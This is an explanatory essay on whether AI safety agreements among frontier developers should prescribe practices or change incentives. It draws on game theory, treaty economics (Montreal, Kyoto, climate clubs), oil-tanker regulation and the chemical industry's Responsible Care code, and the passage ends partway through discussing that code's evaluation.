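# Should AI safety agreements prescribe conduct or change incentives?

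## What is the difference between prescribing conduct and changing incentives?

An AI safety agreement is a commitment among companies or states to limit the dangers of advanced AI. The most important companies here are the frontier developers, which train some of the most capable AI models in existence. They have a reason to want such agreements because careful development is expensive. A developer that spends three months testing a model for dangerous abilities pays for the tests, loses three months of sales, and may lose customers to a less careful rival. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) called this a collective action problem because many companies would probably prefer that everyone develop carefully, but competition gives each of them a reason to hurry.

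In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, publicly called for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount these events in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and explain that the obstacle is each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

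An agreement can address that obstacle in two ways. A conduct-prescribing design mainly lists practices the parties must follow or avoid, while an incentive-changing design mainly changes what they gain or lose from their choices. For example, either design could be used to get models tested by outsiders. "Every developer shall have outsiders test its models" prescribes conduct. A rule that bars models from the market unless outsiders have tested them changes incentives, because a developer that skips the test loses the revenue from the model.

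The contrast comes from the study of treaties between states. The economist Scott Barrett examined several hundred environmental treaties, on subjects including ozone, whaling and overfishing, and found that most had barely changed what states did. Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2005) argues that "treaties should not just tell countries what to do"; they must make it in a country's interest to behave differently. The full theory covers many countries and many kinds of problem, but a two-player game can show its core.

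### Two developers, two choices

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between Careful and Fast without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are payoffs, meaning what each developer gains or loses overall from its choice, given what the other chooses. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B is Careful | B is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is Careful | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A is Fast | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

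If B is Careful, A gets 6 for Careful and 8 for Fast. If B is Fast, A gets 1 for Careful and 3 for Fast. So A does better by 2 by going Fast, whatever B does, and since the table is symmetrical, the same is true for B. Both go Fast and get 3 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had been Careful. This is a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player has one choice that is always better for that player, but everyone ends up worse off than they needed to be when they all make it.

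Now let the two sign a document in which each promises to be Careful. Every number in the table stays where it was. If A expects B to keep the promise, A earns 8 by breaking its own, and if A expects B to cheat, then A had better cheat too. A bare duty changes nothing here. (It would if breaking a promise were costly in itself, because staff resigned or customers left. But then the table was wrong to begin with, and the cost of a broken promise belongs in it.)

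Next, subtract 3 from the payoff of any developer that goes Fast. This could be a fine, or lost sales.

| | B is Careful | B is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is Careful | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| A is Fast | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Careful now beats Fast in both columns, 6 against 5 and 1 against 0, so the dilemma is gone and neither developer has to trust the other. The penalty has to be more than 2 on average, because Fast was ahead by 2. If a fine of 3 is imposed on only half the offenders, it averages 1.5, and a developer still does better by going Fast and paying the fine when caught. If the penalty is big enough, nobody goes Fast and nobody pays it. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, similarly argues that trade sanctions don't have to be carried out when the threat of them works.

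Rewards can have a different effect from punishments. For example, instead of punishing Fast, a government might offer both developers a large contract on the condition that both meet a safety standard. In the first table, this could add 3 to each developer's payoff when both are Careful.

| | B is Careful | B is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is Careful | 9, 9 | 1, 8 |
| A is Fast | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B is Careful, A does better to be Careful too, getting 9 instead of 8. If B is Fast, A does better to be Fast, getting 3 instead of 1. There are therefore two stable outcomes, where neither developer gains by changing course alone: a good one where both are Careful and a bad one where both are Fast. This is a stag hunt, a type of coordination game, in which each developer does best by doing what the other does. The payoffs don't guarantee the good outcome. A should be Careful only if it thinks the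 chance that B will be Careful is above two in three, because being Careful loses A 2 if B is Fast and gains it only 1 if B is Careful.

In this game, a promise alone becomes useful. If both developers announce that they will be Careful, each has a reason to believe the other, because breaking the promise no longer benefits either of them. The promise works like a rule about which side of the road to drive on, which needs little enforcement. Prescribing conduct is therefore hopeless in the first table but may be enough in the last, so it matters a lot which table better describes AI development.

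Askell and colleagues listed five things that help companies cooperate. Four correspond to payoffs in the table: a high shared gain from cooperating (the 6), little to lose if the other side does not reciprocate (the 1), little to gain by exploiting a careful rival (the 8), and a heavy shared loss when nobody cooperates (the 3). The fifth is trust, which makes no difference in the one-off prisoners' dilemma because a developer certain that its rival will be careful still does better by going Fast, earning 8 instead of 6. Trust starts to matter once the payoffs have changed enough to give the game a second stable outcome.

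### Which game are developers in?

People who write about AI races often assume they are prisoners' dilemmas. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing how AI models behave in strategic situations, classifies capability races as prisoners' dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. These classifications are judgments, not measurements, but they are a sensible reminder that one agreement may have to deal with both games at once.

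*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption. It sets out the payoff table that advocates of racing have in mind, in which racing is always the better choice, and argues that the table is wrong for three reasons: haste sacrifices safety, the prize for arriving first may be smaller than it looks, and racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. In the numbers above, this means the 8 is too high. If it falls below 6 and the other payoffs stay the same, the dilemma becomes a coordination game without anyone imposing a penalty.

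A third possibility is that both players do better when both are unsafe than when both are safe. In each round of the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players get 2 each if both are unsafe and 1 each if both are safe. If only one is unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the safe rival gets 0.6. Game theorists call this Deadlock, and it gives the players no reason to want an agreement. An agreement can still benefit both, however, because risk builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each in total. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance that the accumulated risk does not wipe them out. Once the chance of being wiped out passes about 13 per cent, mutual safety is better for both, even though each would still get more in any given round by being unsafe.

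Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern in a richer model. Their two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances independently at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities exceed safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. In a middle range, racing and restraint can both be equilibria, as in the coordination game. When the risk is high, restraint is the only equilibrium.

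None of these works measures what real developers stand to gain or lose, so they cannot establish which game developers are playing. They agree that the answer depends on how large the shared danger is compared with the profit from speed. A designer who is unsure has some reason to prefer the penalty, because a large enough one makes Careful the better choice in all of these games. A list of practices without a penalty helps only where developers would choose Careful anyway once they expected everyone else to.

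### Joining and obeying

So far, the penalty has applied to both developers automatically. In an agreement that parties are free to refuse, it applies only to those who sign. Getting parties to join (participation) is therefore a separate problem from getting them to obey once they have joined (compliance).

The fine of 3 ensures that developers who sign will comply, but it doesn't ensure that they will sign. Suppose B has signed and A has not. B will be Careful, because the fine makes that its better choice whatever A does. A can then go Fast and get 8, whereas signing would have brought it 6. B is left with 1, less than the 3 it had with no agreement, so it has no reason to sign first. One fix is for the agreement to take effect only once both have signed. If A refuses, both go Fast and get 3 each, so A does better by signing. This fix is weaker with ten developers, because nine may decide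 to go ahead without the tenth.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, failed on both participation and compliance. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, points out that the United States never joined. Canada joined and agreed to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were 30 per cent above that target and its government had given up on meeting it. Repairing one failure can also make another worse. When the United States announced that it would not ratify, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for carbon absorbed by their land and forests in return for ratifying, so the treaty gained members but became less effective. Barrett therefore argues that a treaty must require substantial action as well as getting countries to join and comply. The earlier UN framework convention on climate change had nearly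 every country as a member and perfect compliance, but it did not oblige anyone to cut emissions.

Barrett's example of success is the World Trade Organization. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the organization's panels ruled against them. The rules then allowed the European Union to respond with its own tariffs, and it chose politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in the coming presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. The United States never considered leaving the organization, because membership was worth too much. A state can usually withdraw from a treaty after giving notice, and then it has no obligations to comply with, so Barrett argues that compliance is irrelevant if a state loses nothing by staying out. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with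 a Refunding Club* therefore treats staying in as a separate requirement from joining and complying.

A company can decline to join a voluntary pact among developers, as a state can decline to join a treaty, but it cannot opt out of the laws of a country where it operates.

### Triggers and backing

Any rule with consequences has two parts, a trigger and a backing, which arguments about AI agreements often confuse. The trigger is the observable fact on which a reward or penalty depends. The backing is whatever happens to a party that breaks the rule, such as a fine, exclusion or lost business. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classifies methods of enforcement in a similar way, by the kind of sanction, the stage at which enforcers intervene, and who the enforcers are.

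A trigger can be a practice, a measured result or a harm, and Illinois chose a practice. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's law on 6 July 2026, and Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that it was the first in the United States to require yearly independent audits of AI developers. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed the law's requirements, including its own published safety framework. The auditor and the developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

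The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced that September, also prescribes a practice. It would require developers of the largest models to take part in a federal testing programme, but with much heavier penalties than in Illinois. A developer could not release a model without taking part, and would be fined at least $1 million for every day of violation, or at least $365 million over a year. The highest Illinois penalty for a single violation is at most 0.6 per cent of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. The two texts therefore prescribe rather similar conduct but differ enormously in how much they change developers' incentives. The bill requires only participation, however, so a model could do badly in every test and still go on sale.

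To close that gap, a rule has to be triggered by the result rather than the practice. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft Senate bill, still under negotiation, that would let the government stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe, with a right for the company to go to court. This comes closer to addressing what people are worried about, but it depends heavily on the tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* warns that evaluations which reliably measure what assessors want to know are still notoriously hard to build. It is much harder to establish whether a model is safe than whether an audit took place, and a penalty based on a poor test rewards developers for passing that test. Liability removes the need to predict harm, but it applies only after the harm has occurred.

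Every real agreement settles both what is required and what backs the requirement, even if only by default. An agreement that lists practices but no penalties is still backed by whatever damage violators suffer to their reputations, and a market ban has to specify the practice or result that would lift it. The two designs are therefore defined by an agreement's main content. Even a precise requirement needs backing. The Kyoto Protocol gave each industrialized country an emissions limit in exact percentages, but according to Barrett, its negotiators concentrated on those limits and gave little thought to how to enforce them or keep countries in the agreement.

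## Why do treaty scholars say an agreement must change the incentives to join and comply?

Within a country, someone who makes a contract can go to court if the other side breaks it, but states can't rely on anything similar. The International Court of Justice can put pressure on a state that breaks a treaty, but as Barrett points out, no institution can step in and enforce compliance for the good of all. A state may refuse to negotiate, refuse to sign, or sign and later leave. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means that states find it in their own interest to join and comply. Barrett builds his theory on this constraint, asking how much a treaty can achieve if it contains only a promise to behave better.

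### Why only three countries join

Suppose each country decides whether to cut its emissions, and every cut benefits all countries equally. Economists call such a benefit a public good. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, use a version of this choice in which a country gains 5 by not contributing, and each contribution gives every country 2, including the contributor. A country that contributes gives up 5 and gets back 2, which leaves it 3 worse off whatever the others do. This is the prisoners' dilemma with more than two players. With 20 countries, each gets 40 if all contribute and 5 if none does.

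If the countries can negotiate a treaty, each first decides whether to join. The members then decide together whether to contribute, choosing whatever gives them the highest combined payoff. The non-members decide last, and they don't contribute because the treaty hasn't changed their incentives.

A treaty with two members would achieve nothing, because they would get 4 each by contributing and 5 each if neither did. Three members would contribute, because they would then get 6 each. None of them would leave, because the other two would stop contributing and the leaver would drop from 6 to 5. A fourth country would get 8 by joining, but it already gets 11 as an outsider (6 from the members' contributions and 5 from not contributing), so it stays out. The treaty therefore has three members whether the world has 20 countries or 200. With 20 countries, members get 6 each and outsiders get 11,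 but every country would get 40 if all of them contributed.

The three members stay because cooperation would collapse if one of them left. In a larger group, one departure wouldn't end cooperation. If one of four members left, the other three would still do better by continuing to cooperate, and the leaver's payoff would rise from 8 to 11.

If the benefit from each contributor were 0.6 instead of 2, members would need nine contributors to do better than 5, so nine countries would join. With 20 countries, that treaty would achieve nine twentieths of the possible gain, compared with three twentieths when the benefit is 2. The treaty therefore achieves a smaller share of the possible gain when there is more to gain. Barrett finds that cooperation is often hardest in these cases and calls the result depressing. Deterring free riders (countries that enjoy the benefit without contributing) then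 requires stiff penalties, which tend to hurt the countries that impose them, so the threat is hard to believe.

A rather different model, in *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024), also gives the number three. Countries choose how much to cut emissions, and the cost rises with the square of the cut. A larger treaty makes deeper cuts because its members take account of the harm to more partners. In suitable units, each member of a three-country treaty gets 2 whether it stays or leaves, so the treaty just holds. With four members, each gets 4.5 by staying and 6 by leaving, and with ten, 40.5 by staying and 72 by leaving. If cuts become cheaper or emissions more harmful, the values of staying and leaving change in the same proportion, so leaving a treaty of four or ten is still better.

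States deal with each other for decades, so they can threaten to punish cheating later, but that threat may not sustain full cooperation among three or more of them if they can renegotiate. Game theorists have shown that sufficiently patient players can sustain full cooperation in a repeated prisoners' dilemma by punishing cheats. Barrett argues that this result assumes the parties cannot renegotiate, and that they often do. After one country cheats, the others may prefer to resume cooperation rather than carry out a punishment that hurts them too, and the cheat can foresee this.

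Real treaties often have many more than three members. Thirty-seven countries accepted emission limits under the Kyoto Protocol, and nearly every country has joined the 2015 Paris Agreement. Economists call this a paradox, according to Harstad, but large membership doesn't prove that a treaty has overcome free riding. Barrett notes that a treaty negotiated by consensus can include every country and still have each one do too little.

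Some models also produce large treaties that achieve more. In one that Harstad describes, members choose how long their treaty lasts. If a country stays out, the others may sign only a short treaty in the hope that it will soon come back. Short treaties discourage investment in clean technology, because a country that has invested can expect a tighter limit at the next negotiation. The lower investment also hurts the country that stayed out, so more countries prefer to join. The figure of three therefore depends on the model, but the underlying problem is more general. Outsiders benefit from what the members provide, and a list of duties doesn't change that.

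### How Montreal made outsiders want to join

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and air conditioners. Every country has now joined. These chemicals also warm the climate, and Barrett cites an estimate that by 2007 the treaty had reduced greenhouse gas emissions four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol aimed to.

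Like Kyoto, Montreal prescribed exact cuts, but it also made staying out expensive by restricting trade with non-members. The original trade rules, set out in the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) *Article 4*, required members to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and provided for a later ban on products containing them. The amended version that UNEP publishes also required members to stop exporting the main CFCs to non-members from 1993.

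An outsider could therefore trade these chemicals only with other outsiders. This was a small loss while the treaty had few members. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that as more countries joined, the market left to the others shrank, until a critical mass of members all but forced the rest to join. This critical mass is a tipping point, the number of members above which every outsider does better by joining. Each new member made staying out of Montreal less attractive, the opposite of its effect in the emissions game above.

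A country might still hesitate to go first, so the Montreal Protocol took effect only after a minimum number of countries had joined. Barrett and Dannenberg say its negotiators set that minimum with the tipping point in mind. They also cite a statistical study by the economist Ulrich Wagner, who found that the trade restriction led some countries to join because others had. International rules on oil tankers spread in a similar way, since coastal states had reason to keep substandard tankers out of their ports.

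A trade ban usually hurts the countries that impose it, so outsiders may doubt that they will go through with it. Barrett argues that outsiders believed the Montreal Protocol's ban because members had their own reasons to enforce it. If members gave up making CFCs while outsiders carried on, production would move to the outsiders, and the ban prevented this leakage. Members did not have to impose the ban. When Russia threatened to miss its obligations, the other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and Russia complied.

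The treaty also has a provision that designers of other agreements might copy. Members may trade with a non-member if a meeting of the parties determines that it is in full compliance with the controls and has supplied the data to show it. The trigger for the ban is therefore failing to make the cuts, and a country that makes them without signing can escape it. (AI access conditions, which let only those who meet a standard sell in a market or buy chips, can work the same way.)

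Poorer countries faced the threat but were also offered money to comply. In 1990 the parties created a Multilateral Fund, which UNEP says is meant to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of these countries' compliance, meaning the extra expense of doing without the chemicals. Rich countries had paid in $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to Barrett. The fund is still running, and *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), by the treaty's technical panel, TEAP, covers its needs for 2027 to 2029.

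Barrett thinks the payments made the threat of sanctions fair, because some countries that harm the environment have little to gain from protecting it. He is less impressed by payments alone. They replace the problem of getting poor countries to reduce the harm they do with the problem of getting rich countries to pay, which rich countries are also free to refuse.

Kyoto also had a penalty, under which a country that exceeded its limit for 2008 to 2012 by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an additional 130 tonnes in the following period. But as Barrett explains, the limit for that period required the country's own consent, so it could hold out for a generous one and cancel the penalty. It could also miss the new limit and carry the debt forward again. The only punishment others could impose was suspension from trading emission permits. Suspending a large seller would have raised prices for buyers,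 and suspending a large buyer would have hurt sellers. Kyoto also required a minimum number of ratifications before it took effect, but this did little to change behaviour. A threshold helps only if outsiders want to join once the treaty has passed it, and Kyoto gave them no reason to. Barrett advises negotiators to work out what they can enforce before setting the limits.

The contrast between Montreal and Kyoto is a poor test of the theory, because ozone was the easier problem. Barrett acknowledges that ozone loss harmed every country, that substitutes for CFCs were fairly cheap, and that the companies making CFCs were the best placed to sell the replacements. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) quotes Ronald Reagan welcoming Montreal after the Senate had approved it unanimously. It also quotes George W. Bush rejecting Kyoto on the grounds that it would seriously harm the American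 economy, and citing a Senate vote of 95 to 0. The United States apparently wanted Montreal and not Kyoto for reasons unrelated to sanctions. Wagner's finding is better evidence for the trade ban, since it concerns how one country's decision to join affected the next country's.

### Climate clubs and retaliation

Using trade restrictions to enforce emissions agreements is attractive because trade agreements are easier to enforce. If one country raises its tariffs on another, the second can retaliate against that country alone. But if a country responds to a cheat by polluting more, it harms everyone.

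In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus modeled a group of countries that adopts a common carbon tax and puts a tariff on imports from every country outside the group. A country that stays out avoids the tax but faces the tariff. Barrett and Dannenberg report that, for some combinations of tax and tariff, every country joins and nobody pays the tariff. For other combinations, only some countries join, or none do.

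The model assumes that all countries have agreed in advance not to retaliate against the club. Barrett and Dannenberg regard this as the critical assumption and doubt that such a promise would be credible. A country keeps its tariffs low because it expects others to do the same, so a country that faces a new tariff has good reason to impose one in return.

Retaliation by non-members makes joining an agreement less valuable and staying out more valuable. Without retaliation, linking the agreement to trade can make joining always the better choice. With it, the most the link can do in Barrett and Dannenberg's model is create a coordination game like the stag hunt, in which everyone joining and nobody joining are both stable. This happens only if a country gains more from free trade with all the others than from free riding. Otherwise, the prisoners' dilemma remains. Barrett and Dannenberg leave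 open which gain is larger for climate change.

Even in the good case, a country does better by joining only if more than half of the others join. A country that thinks each of the others has an even chance of joining will therefore stay out. Nordhaus used a computer algorithm to find the stable outcomes, which doesn't show whether real countries would reach the good one.

### Linking trade to a public good in the laboratory

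Barrett and Dannenberg tested this on 600 students at two German universities. The students played for money in anonymous groups of five, and their instructions never mentioned trade or public goods. In each of 25 rounds, each player handed in a red card to contribute or a black card to decline. The public good had the same values of 5 and 2 as before. When trade was not linked to contributing, everyone also received the full gains from free trade. When it was linked, contributors and non-contributors put tariffs on each other, so each player gained from trade only with those who had made the same choice.

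The table gives one player's payoff when trade with each partner was worth 3.

| Number of others who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link, player contributes | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| No link, player declines | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| Link, player contributes | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Link, player declines | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

Without the link, declining is always better by 3. With it, contributing is better once at least three others contribute. If everyone contributes, each player gets 22 with or without the link, but only the link makes that outcome stable. The link also adds a risk, since a player who contributes alone gets 2 rather than the 14 they would get without the link. In a second version, where trade with each partner is worth only 1, contributing is better only if all four others contribute, and then only by 14 to 13.

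Every group played five rounds without the link. It then voted on whether to adopt the link for the next five rounds, and repeated the vote three more times. In some groups, a single vote was enough to impose the link on everyone. In others, the link needed three votes out of five when trade gains were high, or four when they were low. Those who had voted for it then had to contribute until the next vote, while those who had voted against it could choose whether to contribute. Twenty groups played each of the four combinations of voting rule and trade gains.

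| Who decides, and gains from trade | Groups linking after first vote | Groups linking after last vote | Contributions in linked groups after first vote | Contributions in linked groups after last vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One player, high | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 85% | 94% |
| Majority, high | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 98% | 99% |
| One player, low | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 58% | 72% |
| Majority, low | 8 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 100% | 100% |

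Groups without the link contributed between 17 and 46 per cent on average. Linked groups therefore contributed more in all four combinations, but they didn't always earn more. When one player could impose the link and trade gains were high, 19 groups tried it at some point and 4 of them failed to coordinate. When gains were low, all 20 groups tried it, fewer than half succeeded, and linked groups never earned significantly more than unlinked ones. Failure also tended to last. In 15 of the 18 cases where coordination broke down, the group either kept the link and continued to fail or dropped the link.

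When a majority had to agree, almost all of the 19 groups that tried the link with high gains coordinated well, as did all 15 that tried it with low gains, partly because the rules obliged the majority to contribute. But requiring a majority also caused delay, as half of the high-gain groups and 12 of the 20 low-gain groups rejected the link at the first vote. With high gains, this delay cancelled out the benefit of better coordination, and average earnings under the two voting rules did not differ significantly. With low gains, the majority rule did better. It also protected the worst-performing quarter of groups in both versions.

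Barrett and Dannenberg ran a third arrangement in which a majority had to vote for the link but nobody then had to contribute. It did no better than letting one player decide. *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), the published version of the study, concludes that the approach needs a majority that both agrees and commits, because a vote that only revealed the players' intentions wasn't enough.

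The experiment greatly simplifies relations between states. Its five players were identical, unlike countries such as the United States and Luxembourg, and free trade was guaranteed in the unlinked game, so the students could not start a wider trade war. The rules also enforced the majority's commitments, which no authority does for states. Barrett and Dannenberg defend this rule on the grounds that, under international law, a treaty in force binds its members until they withdraw. Scholars have long disputed whether states keep their treaties without the threat of a penalty.

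### Do states obey without penalties?

The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states mostly comply with treaties. In their view, states seldom break a treaty because they have calculated that cheating would benefit them. More often, the wording is unclear, or the government lacks the money, expertise or administrative capacity to do what it promised. They therefore proposed managing compliance by clarifying the rules, requiring states to report on their progress and helping those that fall behind. They considered penalties unnecessary for this and possibly counterproductive.

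Their main evidence is that compliance is very high even though few treaties specify a punishment. Barrett accepts this and offers a possible reason. A state that breaks its word may find it harder to enter future agreements, which is a punishment even if no treaty mentions it.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states choose which treaties to sign. If states mainly sign treaties that require what they would have done anyway, compliance will be high and penalties will look unnecessary. The important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties give states a stronger incentive to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

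The climate treaties fit this reply well. The UN framework convention had perfect compliance because it required no cuts. Once Kyoto did require them, Canada missed its target by a wide margin. Neither unclear terms nor a lack of capacity explains the miss, since the target was an exact percentage and Canada is a rich country with a capable government. But Montreal was a deep treaty with high compliance, and both sides can cite it as evidence. Its fund treated poor countries' difficulties as a problem of capacity, much as Chayes and Chayes would recommend, but the treaty was also backed by the threat of trade restrictions. Because Montreal combined the two, we can't tell from the outcome which mattered more.

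The compliance record therefore supports only the conclusion that states rarely need to be punished to keep the promises they have chosen to make. Downs and colleagues are right that it doesn't show states would keep more demanding ones, but their criticism doesn't show that adding penalties would produce deep cooperation. Barrett warns that parties who expect real penalties may weaken their obligations so that they never incur those penalties.

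Barrett (1998) argues that the real constraint on cooperation is deterring free riders, not settling who is right. The worst a member can plausibly do is behave as it would have outside the treaty. So a threat strong enough to stop countries from staying out is also strong enough to stop members from cheating, and no further threat is needed to secure compliance.

This assumes that the other members can see the cheating. Harstad observes that compliance can be harder to secure than participation, because a country that defects can expect the others to keep their promises until they notice. A refusal to sign, by contrast, is public immediately. The assumption is more reasonable for CFCs, which factories make in bulk and ship across borders, than for AI, where a developer that skips a safety test may leave no trace outside its own offices.

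## When have prescribed practices worked, and when have they failed?

The treaties above set targets for whole countries, but an agreement among AI developers would have to govern companies. Rules for oil tankers, chemical plants and nuclear reactors have governed companies for decades. Tankers offer the clearest comparison, because one treaty used two different rules to reduce the same pollution.

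### Two rules for oil tankers

After delivering its cargo, a tanker used to take seawater into some of its empty tanks as ballast and wash out the others. Oil clinging to the tanks mixed with the water, and the captain pumped the mixture overboard before reaching port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil Into the Ocean*, puts the leftover oil at about 0.4 per cent of the cargo, or 400 tons for an average tanker. Tankers were dumping a million tons or more a year because this was the cheapest way to get rid of it.

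MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships, limits how much oil captains may discharge. Within 50 miles of a coast, discharged water must leave no visible trace of oil on the surface. Farther out, the limit is 60 litres of oil per mile. A tanker may discharge no more than one 15,000th of its cargo capacity on any one ballast voyage. For the average tanker, that is less than 7 tons instead of 400, so full compliance would have nearly eliminated these discharges.

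MARPOL also regulates how owners equip their ships. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, so the ballast never touches oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of water. MARPOL required one or the other on large tankers built before 1980, segregated ballast on those built from 1980 to 1982, and both on later ones.

The equipment was a much more expensive way to comply than careful operation. Segregated ballast added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, or $14,000 a voyage in total for a ship that made 400 voyages, and it earned the owner nothing. Careful operation could save $17,000 a voyage because less oil was lost. The industry preferred the discharge limits. Most shipping states objected to the equipment rule but accepted it, largely to head off an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

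Judging by these costs, one would expect owners to respect the discharge limits and evade the equipment rule. Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found the opposite, with "dramatically higher" compliance with the equipment rule. The two rules applied to the same countries over the same period, so Mitchell attributes the difference to how the rules were designed. (The $17,000 may also have tempted shipowners less than it seems to. Oil companies liked the limit on total discharges because it forced independent shipowners to save oil they would otherwise have dumped, which suggests that much of the saving went to whoever owned the cargo.)

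Illegal discharges were hard to detect and punish. Aircraft or naval patrols had to spot them at sea, and only the ship's flag state, the country where it was registered, could prosecute violations of the 60-litre limit. The limit on total discharges seems easier to enforce, because a tanker that arrives to load with clean tanks has almost certainly dumped its residue on the way. But the inspectors who could check the tanks were in oil-exporting countries, which probably had little to gain from cleaner beaches elsewhere. Mitchell observes that countries with strong shipping interests had little desire to regulate tankers, while the countries most concerned about the environment were poorly placed to do it.

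A missing ballast tank, however, is visible in any port for as long as the ship sails. The port state can prosecute the owner and detain the ship until it no longer threatens the marine environment. Detention matters because legal action by the flag state usually takes precedence over action by a port state, as the National Academies explain, and a detained ship earns nothing regardless of who prosecutes. Mitchell adds that the equipment rule was cheap for governments to enforce because it used existing infrastructure, and that it prevented violations instead of merely deterring them. Inspectors could check a tanker during construction, whereas a captain could break the discharge limits on every voyage.

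Barrett reads the tanker case as a change in incentives, much like Montreal's trade ban, because the equipment became more valuable as more ports turned away substandard ships. This explains why owners paid for tanks that earned them nothing and why the standard spread, but not why the discharge limits did worse, since the ships that broke them needed ports just as much. Mitchell's account explains the difference, because a port can only punish violations its inspectors can establish. The two readings are compatible, since the rule prescribed a practice and access to ports gave owners a reason to follow it.

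Mitchell compared whether owners and captains obeyed, not how much oil reached the sea. In 2002 the OECD cited an estimate that illegal discharges from the routine operation of ships still amounted to more than eight Exxon Valdez spills a year. The estimate was not limited to tankers, so it doesn't show that the equipment failed. But a regulator that counts ballast tanks could report excellent compliance while ships were still discharging a lot of oil.

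### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with a code called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. The code had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, worker safety, emergency planning and dealings with customers.

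Companies had a lot of freedom in how they followed the code. It required them to keep reducing waste but let them choose by how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check the report. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member for persistent violations but had never done so.

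King and Lenox tested whether the code reduced pollution, using the emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, of which 130 companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant would normally emit each year, given its size and branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level. They then compared how quickly the scores of members and non-members improved.

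Members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes, but statistically significant. Compared with the years before the code, non-members' yearly rate of reducing toxic emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by only about 2. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period, so a trade association could have cited a large reduction that owed little to its code.

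King and Lenox also found that companies with high emissions for their size and branch of the industry were more likely to be members. Some may have joined because membership made them look as responsible as everyone else, and others because they wanted help. If the companies that joined were those that found pollution hardest to cut, their slow progress could be due to that difficulty rather than to the code. To allow for this, King and Lenox compared each company's progress before and after it joined or left. The difference between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant, but so few companies had changed status that this test could have missed a real effect.

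Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought these results were inconclusive and distrusted some of the data. King and Lenox had tracked plant size using each plant's reported ratio of one year's output to the previous year's, but a plant whose output fell by 20 per cent might report this ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80.

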